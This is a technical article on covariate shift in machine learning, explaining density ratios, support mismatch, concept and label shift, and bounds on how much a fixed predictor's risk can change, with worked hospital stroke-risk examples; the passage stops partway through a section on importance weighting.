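# Covariate shift and bounds on how much a predictor's performance can change

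## What does covariate shift assume?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a prediction model's inputs between training and use, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Statisticians call these inputs covariates. People seldom use a model on data exactly like its training data, so estimating how well it will do on new data requires an assumption about what has stayed fixed. The assumption that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed fixed is one of the most widely studied.

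Take a hospital that builds a model to predict, from a patient's age and blood pressure, whether the patient will have a stroke within five years. Age and blood pressure together make up the input, $X$. The outcome is the label, $Y$. The model itself is a predictor, $h$: a rule that turns each input $x$ into a prediction $h(x)$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a prediction was once the outcome comes in. For yes-or-no predictions the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of the predictor is its expected loss under a stated distribution $P$ of inputs and labels,

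$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X), Y)],$$

so that with the zero-one loss the risk is simply the probability of an error.

A second hospital, where the patients are older, now uses the first hospital's model $h$ without retraining it. Patients at the first hospital follow the source distribution, $P$, and patients at the second follow the target distribution, $Q$. The performance change is the model's risk under $Q$ (the target risk) minus its risk under $P$ (the source risk), or $R_Q(h) - R_P(h)$.

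Covariate shift is the assumption that

$$Q(X) \neq P(X) \quad\text{but}\quad Q(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid X = x).$$

Any joint distribution splits into the distribution of the inputs times the distribution of the label given the input. Under covariate shift the two hospitals therefore look like this:

$$\text{source: } P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{target: } Q(x,y) = Q(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

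Only the first factor differs. The second hospital sees more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same chance of a stroke in either place.

The predictor's risk can still change under this assumption. If $h$ makes most of its mistakes on old patients, it will make more mistakes at a hospital with more old patients. Retraining can also still be useful. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) warns that a method trained on finite data may learn a simple function that fits well where the source inputs are dense but badly where the target inputs are dense.

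### Label shift and concept shift

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes how common each label is, $P(Y)$, but not the distribution of inputs given the label, $P(X \mid Y)$. In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. Label shift generally rules out covariate shift because it changes $P(Y \mid X)$. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If the share of all patients who have flu rises from 5% to 20%, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a patient with a fever has flu rises from 30% to 67%.

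Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, as when a new drug halves the stroke rate at every age and blood pressure. For problems where the inputs cause the label, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term only when $P(X)$ stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, whether or not $P(X)$ also changes. The broader definition is more useful for bounding performance, because any change in $P(Y \mid X)$ breaks the covariate shift assumption. Under that definition, the flu epidemic is also an example of concept shift.

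No training procedure can protect against concept shift of arbitrary size. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case for two classes, in which every conditional probability $p$ becomes $1-p$. The old and new tasks then directly contradict each other, although the inputs are unchanged. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with concept shift requires a later round of learning, for instance from new labels.

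### The origin of the term, and the density ratio

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira studied how best to fit a parametric model to data from sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal if the model has the right form. Otherwise, the best choice in large samples is to weight each observation by the population density of its covariate divided by the density in the sample.

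That quotient is the density ratio, or importance weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of the inputs under target and source. Say that patients of 65 and over make up 20% of the first hospital and 60% of the second, and that the hospitals differ in nothing else. Then $w$ is 3 for the older group and 0.5 for the younger, and an average over the first hospital's patients with these weights reproduces the second hospital's mix. Weighting of this kind is still the standard correction, as *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) describes it.

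A 2006 conference workshop on the subject for machine learning researchers led to the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). The book uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and use, and treats covariate shift as a simpler special case. Researchers took a while to agree on the terms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote Shimodaira's defining sentence, which mentions only the change in the inputs, and they found one later paper that defined covariate shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the opposite of the usual meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) discusses covariate shift as part of robustness to distributional change, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) links particular causes of shift to particular safety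 problems.

### Inputs that the source never produces

The density ratio is defined only if the source gives positive probability to every region of inputs that has positive probability under the target. When this condition fails, there is a support mismatch. For example, if the first hospital never treats anyone over 90 and the second one does, computing the ratio for those patients means dividing by zero.

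There is a deeper problem, which is that $P(Y \mid X)$ is undefined for those patients. By definition, the conditional probability of a stroke is any function $g(x)$ that gives the right totals under the source. For every set $A$ of inputs it must satisfy

$$P(Y = 1,\, X \in A) = \int_A g(x)\,P(dx).$$

Changing $g$ for ages above 90 leaves these totals the same, because the source gives those ages no probability. A stroke risk of 1% for 95-year-olds therefore satisfies the definition as well as a risk of 99%. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove more generally that under support mismatch, the average of a source conditional probability over the target inputs is arbitrary, so no amount of source data is enough to estimate it. (They define mismatch slightly more narrowly, using the closed set that carries a distribution's probability.) They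 therefore redefine concept shift by pairing source inputs with nearby target inputs, an approach that belongs with the bounds for known target inputs.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, notes that when source and target share no inputs, some function always serves as the conditional probability for both. Every such target therefore formally satisfies covariate shift, and the assumption excludes none of them. Some textbook examples come close to this case. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a classifier trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. If the source never produces anything like a cartoon, the equation $Q(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't constrain how cartoons are labeled. The example is persuasive because readers already believe that a cartoon cat is still a cat, and the photographs are no evidence for or against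 that belief.

Where source and target overlap, the assumption could be false, and checking it requires labels from the target. A second hospital that follows its patients for five years, for example, can compare its stroke rates with the first hospital's at the same age and blood pressure. It can't do this for patients over 90, because the first hospital has no rate for them. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and untestable, and worry that it could lead to silent failures. "Untestable" fits the case they have in mind, with little or no labelled data from the target, but is too strong when labels are available.

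### When the assumption is reasonable

One good reason to believe in covariate shift is that the inputs cause the label. In the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes the population's habits but doesn't change the risk for a person whose habits stay the same (leaving aside passive smoking, as Storkey does).

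Schölkopf and colleagues treat the distribution of an effect given its cause as a mechanism, and assume that the mechanism carries no information about how often each cause occurs. A change in how often the causes occur is therefore no reason to expect the mechanism to change. Their example is predicting splicing patterns from genomic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery is plausibly stable across evolution. This argument makes a stable mechanism plausible but does not prove it, and they also assume that no unobserved variable influences both cause and effect.

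The argument fails when the label causes the inputs. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so a program that reads digits infers a cause from its effect, and $P(Y \mid X)$ then depends on how common each digit is. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that medical diagnosis usually has the same direction, because the disease causes the symptoms. The covariate shift assumption is more plausible for a model that predicts a future stroke from age and blood pressure than for one that infers a present infection from a fever.

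Selection gives a second reason, which needs no causal argument. If the target is a whole population, and a person with input $x$ enters the training sample with probability $s(x)$ regardless of the label, then the density of $(x, y)$ in the sample is proportional to $s(x)\,q(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and the density of $x$ is proportional to $s(x)\,q(x)$. Dividing the first by the second shows that $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged. The density ratio is proportional to $1/s(x)$, and there is a support mismatch wherever $s(x)$ is zero but $q(x)$ is positive. Experimenters can also use selection to create covariate shift deliberately. *TAFFY* (2026) picks a random centre in the input space and gives table rows less weight the further they lie from it, which leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged wherever the shifted inputs have support.

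Covariate shift assumes that selection does not depend on the label. If people collecting handwritten characters throw away the illegible ones, and some characters are more often illegible than others, selection does depend on the label. Storkey uses this example for sample selection bias, and notes that without this dependence the problem reduces to simple covariate shift.

### Leaving out an input

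Whether covariate shift holds depends on the predictor's inputs as well as the two populations. In a simplified version of the hospital example, the only inputs are whether the patient is 65 or over and whether the patient has high blood pressure. Suppose that a quarter of patients in each age group at both hospitals have high blood pressure, and that patients 65 or over make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 60% of the second's. The invented stroke risks below are the same at both hospitals for each combination of the two inputs, so covariate shift holds exactly.

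| Blood pressure | Under 65 | 65 and over | First hospital, all ages | Second hospital, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| High | 3% | 15% | 5.4% | 10.2% |

Now drop age from the data. Each figure in the last two columns is an average over the age groups, for instance $0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 5.4\%$. An analyst who sees only blood pressure finds that its distribution is the same at both hospitals, and that the stroke risk at each level has nearly doubled. That is concept shift even on the narrow definition. Yet no patient's risk has changed. In symbols, with $a$ for age and $b$ for blood pressure,

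$$Q(y \mid b) = \sum_a P(y \mid a, b)\, Q(a \mid b),$$

and the second factor differs between the hospitals.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a label with one observed and one unobserved cause. The observed cause keeps a stable relation to the label only when the shift does not affect the unobserved one. Reddy and colleagues point out that covariate, label and concept shift can all occur together when an unobserved cause also influences the observed inputs. In their simulation, the label rises with the input within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope.

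Tasche proves that dropping inputs preserves covariate shift for every target without support mismatch only if the remaining inputs are sufficient, meaning that they predict the label as well as the full set does. Suppose the target is a clinic that admits only the first hospital's patients aged 65 and over. Covariate shift holds with both inputs, but with blood pressure alone, the risk at high blood pressure jumps from 5.4% to 15%. Some possible subgroup will show such a jump unless the omitted inputs add nothing to the prediction. For one particular target, the assumption may still hold by chance if the mix of omitted inputs stays the same.

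Measuring an input more coarsely has the same effect as omitting it. In another of Tasche's examples, replacing a continuous input with a record of only whether it exceeds a threshold breaks covariate shift, whatever the threshold. Covariate shift can also fail when a model compresses its inputs into a learned representation.

Adding inputs does not always help, though. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a flu predictor for several medical sites that uses age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. The sites differ in the ages of their patients and in how well they measure temperature. Because both flu and the site affect the recorded temperature, the chance of flu given a particular temperature reading differs between sites. Covariate shift therefore fails for the full set of inputs, although it holds for age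 and exposure alone. In the paper's simulation, a classifier with all three inputs lost accuracy as the differences between sites grew, while one without temperature stayed stable.

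## How is a change in performance expressed, for one loss and for many?

For a fixed predictor under covariate shift, the performance change is a covariance between two functions of the input. One is the density ratio $w(x)$, which measures how much more common an input becomes. The other is the conditional risk, the expected loss at a given input:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), Y) \mid X = x].$$

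With zero-one loss, $m(x)$ is the chance that the model makes a mistake on a patient with input $x$. It depends on $P(Y \mid X)$ but not on how common such patients are, so it is the same at both hospitals. Averaging it over each hospital's patients gives the two risks, $R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_P[m(X)]$ and $R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_Q[m(X)]$.

The density ratio turns the target average into a source average:

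$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_Q[m(X)] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,m(X)].$$

This step requires that there is no support mismatch and that the averages are finite, conditions that Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, spell out. Replacing $m$ by the constant 1 in the same equation gives $\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)] = 1$. Multiplying the source risk by $\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)]$ therefore changes nothing, and

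$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(h) - R_P(h) &= \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,m(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)]\;\mathbb{E}_P[m(X)] \\ &= \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\, m(X)\big). \end{aligned}$$

The loss itself can take the place of $m(X)$. At a given $x$ the ratio is a fixed number, so averaging $w(x)\,\ell(h(x),Y)$ over the labels gives $w(x)\,m(x)$. Hence

$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\, \ell(h(X),Y)\big).$$

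Greenfeld and Shalit (2020), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, write the same quantity as the source average of $(w(X)-1)$ times the loss. This version is more practical because an analyst with labelled source data sees individual losses but would have to estimate $m$. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends it to source data where only some people's outcomes are recorded. Each recorded loss gets a second weight, equal to 1 divided by the probability that someone with that input has a recorded outcome. This works if, among people with the same input, it is effectively random whose outcome gets recorded.

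### A worked example

Let $X$ be 1 for patients aged 80 and over and 0 for everyone else. The older group makes up 10% of patients at the source and 50% at the target. The predictor always predicts 0, meaning no stroke, and the loss is zero-one, so the conditional risk is the chance of a stroke.

| Input | Source share | Target share | Density ratio $w$ | Conditional risk $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
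| $X=0$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.05 |
| $X=1$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 |

The source risk is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.085$ and the target risk is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.225$, so the performance change is 0.14. The covariance of $w$ and $m$, which uses only source averages, is also 0.14. The average of $w$ is $0.9 \times 0.556 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1$ and the average of $w \times m$ is $0.9 \times 0.556 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.40 = 0.225$, so the covariance is $0.225 - 1 \times 0.085 = 0.14$.

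With only two possible inputs, the covariance reduces to a product:

$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \big[Q(X{=}1) - P(X{=}1)\big]\,\big[m(1) - m(0)\big] = 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.14.$$

### When performance changes

The product is zero if either factor is zero, and the general case is similar. If $m$ is constant, no change in the input distribution can affect the risk. If $m$ varies, the shift affects the risk only if it moves probability towards inputs with higher or lower conditional risk. For example, a stroke model that does equally well on left-handed and right-handed patients will have the same risk at a hospital with twice as many left-handed patients, other things being equal.

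Performance can also improve. If the target in the worked example were a clinic with no patients over 80, the risk would fall from 0.085 to 0.05.

Two predictors with nearly the same source risk can have very different risks after a shift. In an example from Greenfeld and Shalit, the input is 0 or 1, the label equals the input, and 0 is very rare. One predictor always outputs 1, and the other outputs $x - 0.01$. If the loss is squared error and the source probability of 0 is 0.00005, the constant predictor has a source risk of 0.00005 and the other has a source risk of 0.0001, so ordinary training favors the constant predictor. If the two inputs then swap frequencies, the constant predictor's risk rises to 0.99995. The other predictor's risk stays at 0.0001 because its error is the same at both inputs.

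A risk that changes little can still be large. A predictor that outputs $x - 10$ also has the same error at both inputs, so its risk never changes, but that risk is 100. Similarly, covariate shift does not change the risk of a model that is no better than a coin flip for every patient. Any guarantee about the target risk has to add the source risk to a bound on the change.

If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes as well, a second term appears. Writing $m_P$ and $m_Q$ for the conditional risks at source and target,

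$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(X), m_P(X)\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[m_Q(X) - m_P(X)\big].$$

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes a similar separation. One component describes how probability moves between inputs, and another corrects for conditional shift and is zero under covariate shift.

The split between the two terms depends on which inputs the analyst records. In the earlier example with age and blood pressure, a model that always predicts "no stroke" has a risk of 2.7% at the first hospital and 5.1% at the second. With both inputs in the data, the covariance accounts for the whole difference of 2.4 percentage points. If the data omit age, only blood pressure remains, and its distribution is the same at both hospitals, so $w$ is 1 everywhere and the covariance is zero. All 2.4 points come from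 the concept shift term. A bound on the covariance would be correct in both cases, but in the second it would not include any of the increase.

### The worst case over targets and losses

The identity gives the change for one known target and one known loss. Often neither is known at training time. The natural quantity is then the largest change over a target set $\mathcal{Q}$ and a class of losses $\mathcal{L}$:

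$$\Delta(h) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \sup_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\; \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w_Q(X),\, \ell(h(X), Y)\big),$$

where $w_Q$ is the density ratio for the target $Q$, and "sup" means the least upper bound. Every bound in the next four sections is a bound on this covariance, for a particular choice of targets and losses.

The set of losses and the set of targets both need limits. Suppose that in the worked example a missed stroke has loss $c$, a correct prediction has loss 0, and the older group's share at the target is $q$. The change is then $0.35\,c\,(q - 0.1)$. If $c$ is at most 1 and $q$ is at most 0.5, the worst case is 0.14. If $q$ can be anything up to 1, the worst case is 0.315, because the target may consist entirely of older patients, on whom the model does worst. Without a cap on $c$ there is no worst case, because doubling the loss doubles the change.

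A guarantee over many losses is useful mainly because the people who train a model often don't know how its users will weigh its errors. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts adverse medical events. An intensive care doctor who has to act quickly may care most about the number of mistakes, which is zero-one loss. An actuary needs accurate probabilities and may prefer squared loss. Each may also care about a different group of patients.

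Restricting attention to a group with source probability $P_g$ is a covariate shift with density ratio $1/P_g$ inside the group and 0 outside. Balakrishnan and colleagues train a single model that outputs probabilities, and each user then chooses the prediction that minimises their own expected loss under those probabilities. For every loss and group in the chosen classes, the result is within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{P_g}$ of the best predictor in a comparison class. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, this tolerance is $10\varepsilon$. With finitely many groups, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The idea of training once for many losses goes back to *Omnipredictors* (2021), which dealt with a single distribution.

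A class of losses can be too rich for such guarantees even if every loss in it lies between 0 and 1. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study a forecaster who makes $T$ predictions in sequence, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise. They consider proper losses, for which reporting the true probability minimizes expected loss. They prove that for any forecaster there are a sequence and a bounded proper loss for which its expected total loss is at least $T/12$ worse than that of the better of two simple linear predictors. Proper losses may jump at any threshold, and an adversary can choose the threshold after seeing the outcomes. Balakrishnan and colleagues can still cover all bounded proper losses, up to rescaling, because their data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The impossibility therefore comes from combining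 a rich class of losses with an adversarial sequence.

These results allow each user to adapt the model's output, whereas $\Delta(h)$ measures how much worse a fixed predictor can get. Greenfeld and Shalit bound a version of $\Delta(h)$ in which the loss depends only on the residual, $Y - h(X)$. For yes-or-no predictions, the residual is 1 for a missed stroke, $-1$ for a false alarm and 0 for a correct prediction. Such losses can therefore give each kind of mistake any weight, but they can't give a missed stroke more weight in a younger patient, because they don't depend on the input.

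### Performance change and regret

The performance change compares one predictor under two distributions. Regret, also called excess risk, compares two predictors under one distribution. The target regret of $h$ is its target risk minus the lowest target risk that any predictor in a class $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve:

$$\operatorname{Regret}_Q(h) = R_Q(h) - \inf_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R_Q(h').$$

In the worked example, the risk rises by 0.14, but the regret is zero at both hospitals. Even in the older group, a stroke is less likely than not, so always predicting 0 makes the fewest mistakes possible. The risk rises because the older patients' outcomes are harder to predict.

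If a missed stroke has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, predicting a stroke gives the lower expected loss whenever its probability is above 0.2, so the best predictor now outputs 1 for the older group.

| | Source | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of always predicting 0 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Risk of the best predictor | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Regret of always predicting 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

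Better decisions could have avoided 0.40 of the 0.56 increase. Even someone who knew every patient's exact risk would incur the remaining 0.16. More generally, the best predictor depends on the loss. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases: the best prediction is the mean of the label given the input under squared loss, a quantile under check loss, and the more likely of two classes under hinge loss.

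Choosing a predictor by its worst risk and by its worst regret can therefore give different answers. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with squared loss and two distributions. The outcome is always 0.1 under the first and a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 under the second. The predictor must be a constant, either 0.3 or 0.6. Predicting 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 under the first distribution and 0.29 under the second, while predicting 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst risk selects 0.6, because both predictions have their highest risk under the coin flip and 0.6 has the lower risk there. But 0.6 has a regret of 0.21 under the first distribution, while the regret of 0.3 is never more than 0.03, so minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

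Minimising the worst risk is sometimes better than minimising the worst regret. Agarwal and Zhang also describe three predictors evaluated under two distributions. The first predictor has a risk of 0 under one distribution and 1 under the other. The second has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has a risk slightly over 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.4 under the other. Minimising the worst regret selects the second predictor. Minimising the worst risk selects the third, which is almost as good under the first distribution and much better under the other.

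The covariance identity also applies to comparisons between two predictors because, as *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, the "loss" may be the difference between their losses. If their conditional risks are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the shift changes the gap between their risks by $\operatorname{Cov}_P(w(X),\, m_1(X) - m_2(X))$. Noise that affects both predictors equally cancels out of the difference.

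Because of this cancellation, bounding regret can require a weaker assumption than bounding a change in performance. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) aims for a small target regret and assumes only that the mean of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. Under squared loss, $m(x)$ is the squared distance between $h(x)$ and that mean, plus the variance of the label at $x$. This variance is the same for every predictor, so it drops out of any comparison. If the second hospital records a numerical outcome with a noisier instrument that is still right on average, every predictor's risk rises by the same amount and regret doesn't change.

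### Which predictor the source data lead to

So far the predictor has been fixed. Covariate shift can also affect which predictor training produces, because training on source data favours predictors that do well on source inputs. Whether this matters in the long run depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true $P(Y \mid X)$.

Suppose that a model with parameter $\theta$ gives the label a probability (or density) $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and that the true parameter is $\theta^*$. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(Y \mid X)$. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, compares $\theta$ with $\theta^*$ one input at a time:

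$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(Y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\theta^*}(Y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0.$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. No parameter does better than the true one at any input, so none does better on average, whatever the distribution of inputs. The true parameter is therefore best for both the source and the target. Maximum likelihood will find it with enough source data, as long as the source inputs vary enough to identify it.

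A misspecified model has no parameter that is best at every input, so training fits the inputs that are common in the training data at the expense of rarer ones. In the worked example, a model that estimates a separate stroke probability for each age group learns 0.05 and 0.40 from either hospital. A model that ignores age and estimates a single probability learns 0.085 from source data, the overall stroke rate there, but the best single probability for the target is 0.225. Weighting each source patient by $w$ fixes this, since the weighted stroke rate is 0.225.

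Under squared loss the results are as follows, with regret measured against the best predictor that the same model can represent.

| Trained on the source without weights | Source risk | Target risk | Change | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probability for each group | 0.067 | 0.144 | 0.077 | 0 |
| One probability for everyone | 0.078 | 0.194 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

The correctly specified model's risk more than doubles even though the model has learned everything it could. A correct model removes the effect of the shift on learning, but not the change in performance. The table also shows how much regret depends on the comparison class. The single probability has a target regret of 0.050 instead of 0.020 when it is measured against the model with separate probabilities.

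In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira established both halves of this contrast for large samples. For moderate samples, the paper places the best weights between uniform weights and the full density ratio, and proposes choosing them with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, made the correctly specified case precise for finite samples. Under regularity conditions, and once the number of source examples $n$ is large enough, the target regret of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most of order

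$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information at source and target. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ captures how uncertain the source data leave the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ how much errors in them matter at the target. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case over nearby parameters, even if it uses the density ratio.

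The size of the shift still affects how much data is needed. In the paper's linear regression example, the source inputs are standard normal in $d$ dimensions, and the target inputs are normal with mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The trace is then $\|\alpha\|^2 + \sigma^2 d$. With 10 inputs and $\sigma = 1$, moving the mean by a distance of 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110, so the same bound on regret requires about 11 times as much data.

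Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be close to correctly specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, agree that greater capacity helps, but note that flexible models can be misspecified too, for example if a model produces only smooth functions and the true relation has a jump. They analyse kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that fits functions built from a kernel. As the data grow, its predictor converges to the best available approximation to the true function for the source if trained without weights, or for the target if trained with density-ratio weights.

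Weights can affect how fast the regret shrinks even when a flexible model is correctly specified. Feng and colleagues study kernel methods whose function class contains the best predictor. When the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted method learns at the optimal rate for squared loss, up to a logarithmic factor. When only the average of the squared ratio $w(X)^2$ under the source is bounded, a few inputs may have very large ratios, and the unweighted method is no longer optimal. Weighting by the ratio, with the largest values cut off at a threshold, then restores a near-optimal rate.

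## What can be bounded when the target inputs are known?

A hospital about to adopt the stroke model has its patients' ages and blood pressures years before it learns which of them have strokes. An analyst can estimate the density ratio $w(x)$ by comparing these unlabelled target inputs with the source inputs. Under covariate shift, the performance change is $\operatorname{Cov}_P(w(X), m(X))$, so once $w$ is estimated, only the conditional risk $m$ remains to be measured or bounded.

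### Bounds from the density ratio

The simplest bound replaces the ratio by its largest value, $B$. If the loss is never negative,

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,m(X)] \le B\,R_P(h).$$

In the worked example, patients aged 80 and over go from 10% of the source to 50% of the target, and the predictor always outputs "no stroke". The largest ratio is 5 and the source risk is 0.085, so the target risk is at most $5 \times 0.085 = 0.425$, while its actual value is 0.225. The bound is loose because it multiplies every source error by 5, the ratio for older patients. More than half of the source errors (0.045 of the 0.085) are on younger patients, who are less common in the target.

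If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the change is at most the total variation distance between the input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set $A$ of inputs:

$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_X, Q_X) = \sup_A |Q(X \in A) - P(X \in A)|.$$

Older patients are the set with the largest difference, so the distance is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The risk would change by that much only if the model were wrong about every older patient and right about every younger one. If the analyst knows that $m$ stays within a narrower range, the bound shrinks in proportion. Here $m$ runs from 0.05 to 0.40, so the bound is $0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.14$, which equals the actual change.

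The total variation bound is still useful under support mismatch, which makes the largest ratio infinite. Suppose 5% of the target patients are over 90 and the source has none. The bound allows for the model being wrong about all of them, which adds at most 0.05 to the error rate.

A third bound comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Because $w$ has mean 1 under the source, its variance is $\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2] - 1$. This is the chi-square divergence $\chi^2(Q_X \| P_X)$, as Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, point out. Hence

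$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(Q_X \| P_X)}\;\operatorname{sd}_P(m(X)).$$

In the example, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is 2.778, so the first factor is $\sqrt{1.778} = 1.333$. The standard deviation of $m$ is 0.105, and the product is exactly 0.14. A covariance equals the two standard deviations times the correlation, and the bound sets the correlation to 1. With only two possible inputs, a graph of $m$ against $w$ has two points, which always lie on a straight line. The correlation is therefore 1 or $-1$, and the bound equals the size of the actual change.

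With more inputs, the bound can be above zero even when the risk doesn't change. Suppose the second hospital has the same age mix as the first but 20% left-handed patients instead of 10%, and handedness is unrelated to age or strokes. The risk is then the same at both hospitals. The ratio is 2 for left-handed patients and 0.889 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.333 and the bound on the change is $0.333 \times 0.105 = 0.035$.

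The analyst also has to estimate $m$, which can be hard with many inputs. Using the individual losses avoids this, but their standard deviation includes the randomness of the labels. In the original example, this raises the standard deviation from 0.105 to 0.279 and the bound on the change from 0.14 to 0.372.

| Bound in the worked example | Target risk at most |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 0.425 |
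| Total variation | 0.485 |
| Chi-square, with the standard deviation of $m$ | 0.225 |
| Chi-square, with the standard deviation of the losses | 0.457 |
| Actual target risk | 0.225 |

Other moments of the ratio give a whole family of bounds. By Hölder's inequality, for any order $\alpha > 1$,

$$R_Q(h) \le \mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha]^{1/\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[m^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

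The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ puts the same moment on a logarithmic scale: $D_\alpha(Q_X \| P_X) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha]$. At order 2, the bound in the example is $1.667 \times 0.135$, or just over 0.225. As the order grows, the first factor approaches the largest ratio and the second approaches the source risk, so the bound approaches the earlier value of 0.425.

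Low orders matter because the largest ratio is often infinite. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the source and target inputs are normal with the same mean, but the source variance is 0.9 and the target variance is 1. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, so the first bound gives no finite limit. The second moment is still only 1.006, because inputs with very large ratios are extremely rare. If the source variance were 0.5 or less, the second moment would be infinite too.

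### Weighting the source data

An analyst who knows $w$ can estimate the target risk instead of bounding it. The importance-weighted estimate is the average of $w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i), y_i)$ over $n$ labelled source examples. It is right on average, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)^2\,\ell(h(X),Y)^2\big] - R_Q(h)^2\Big),$$

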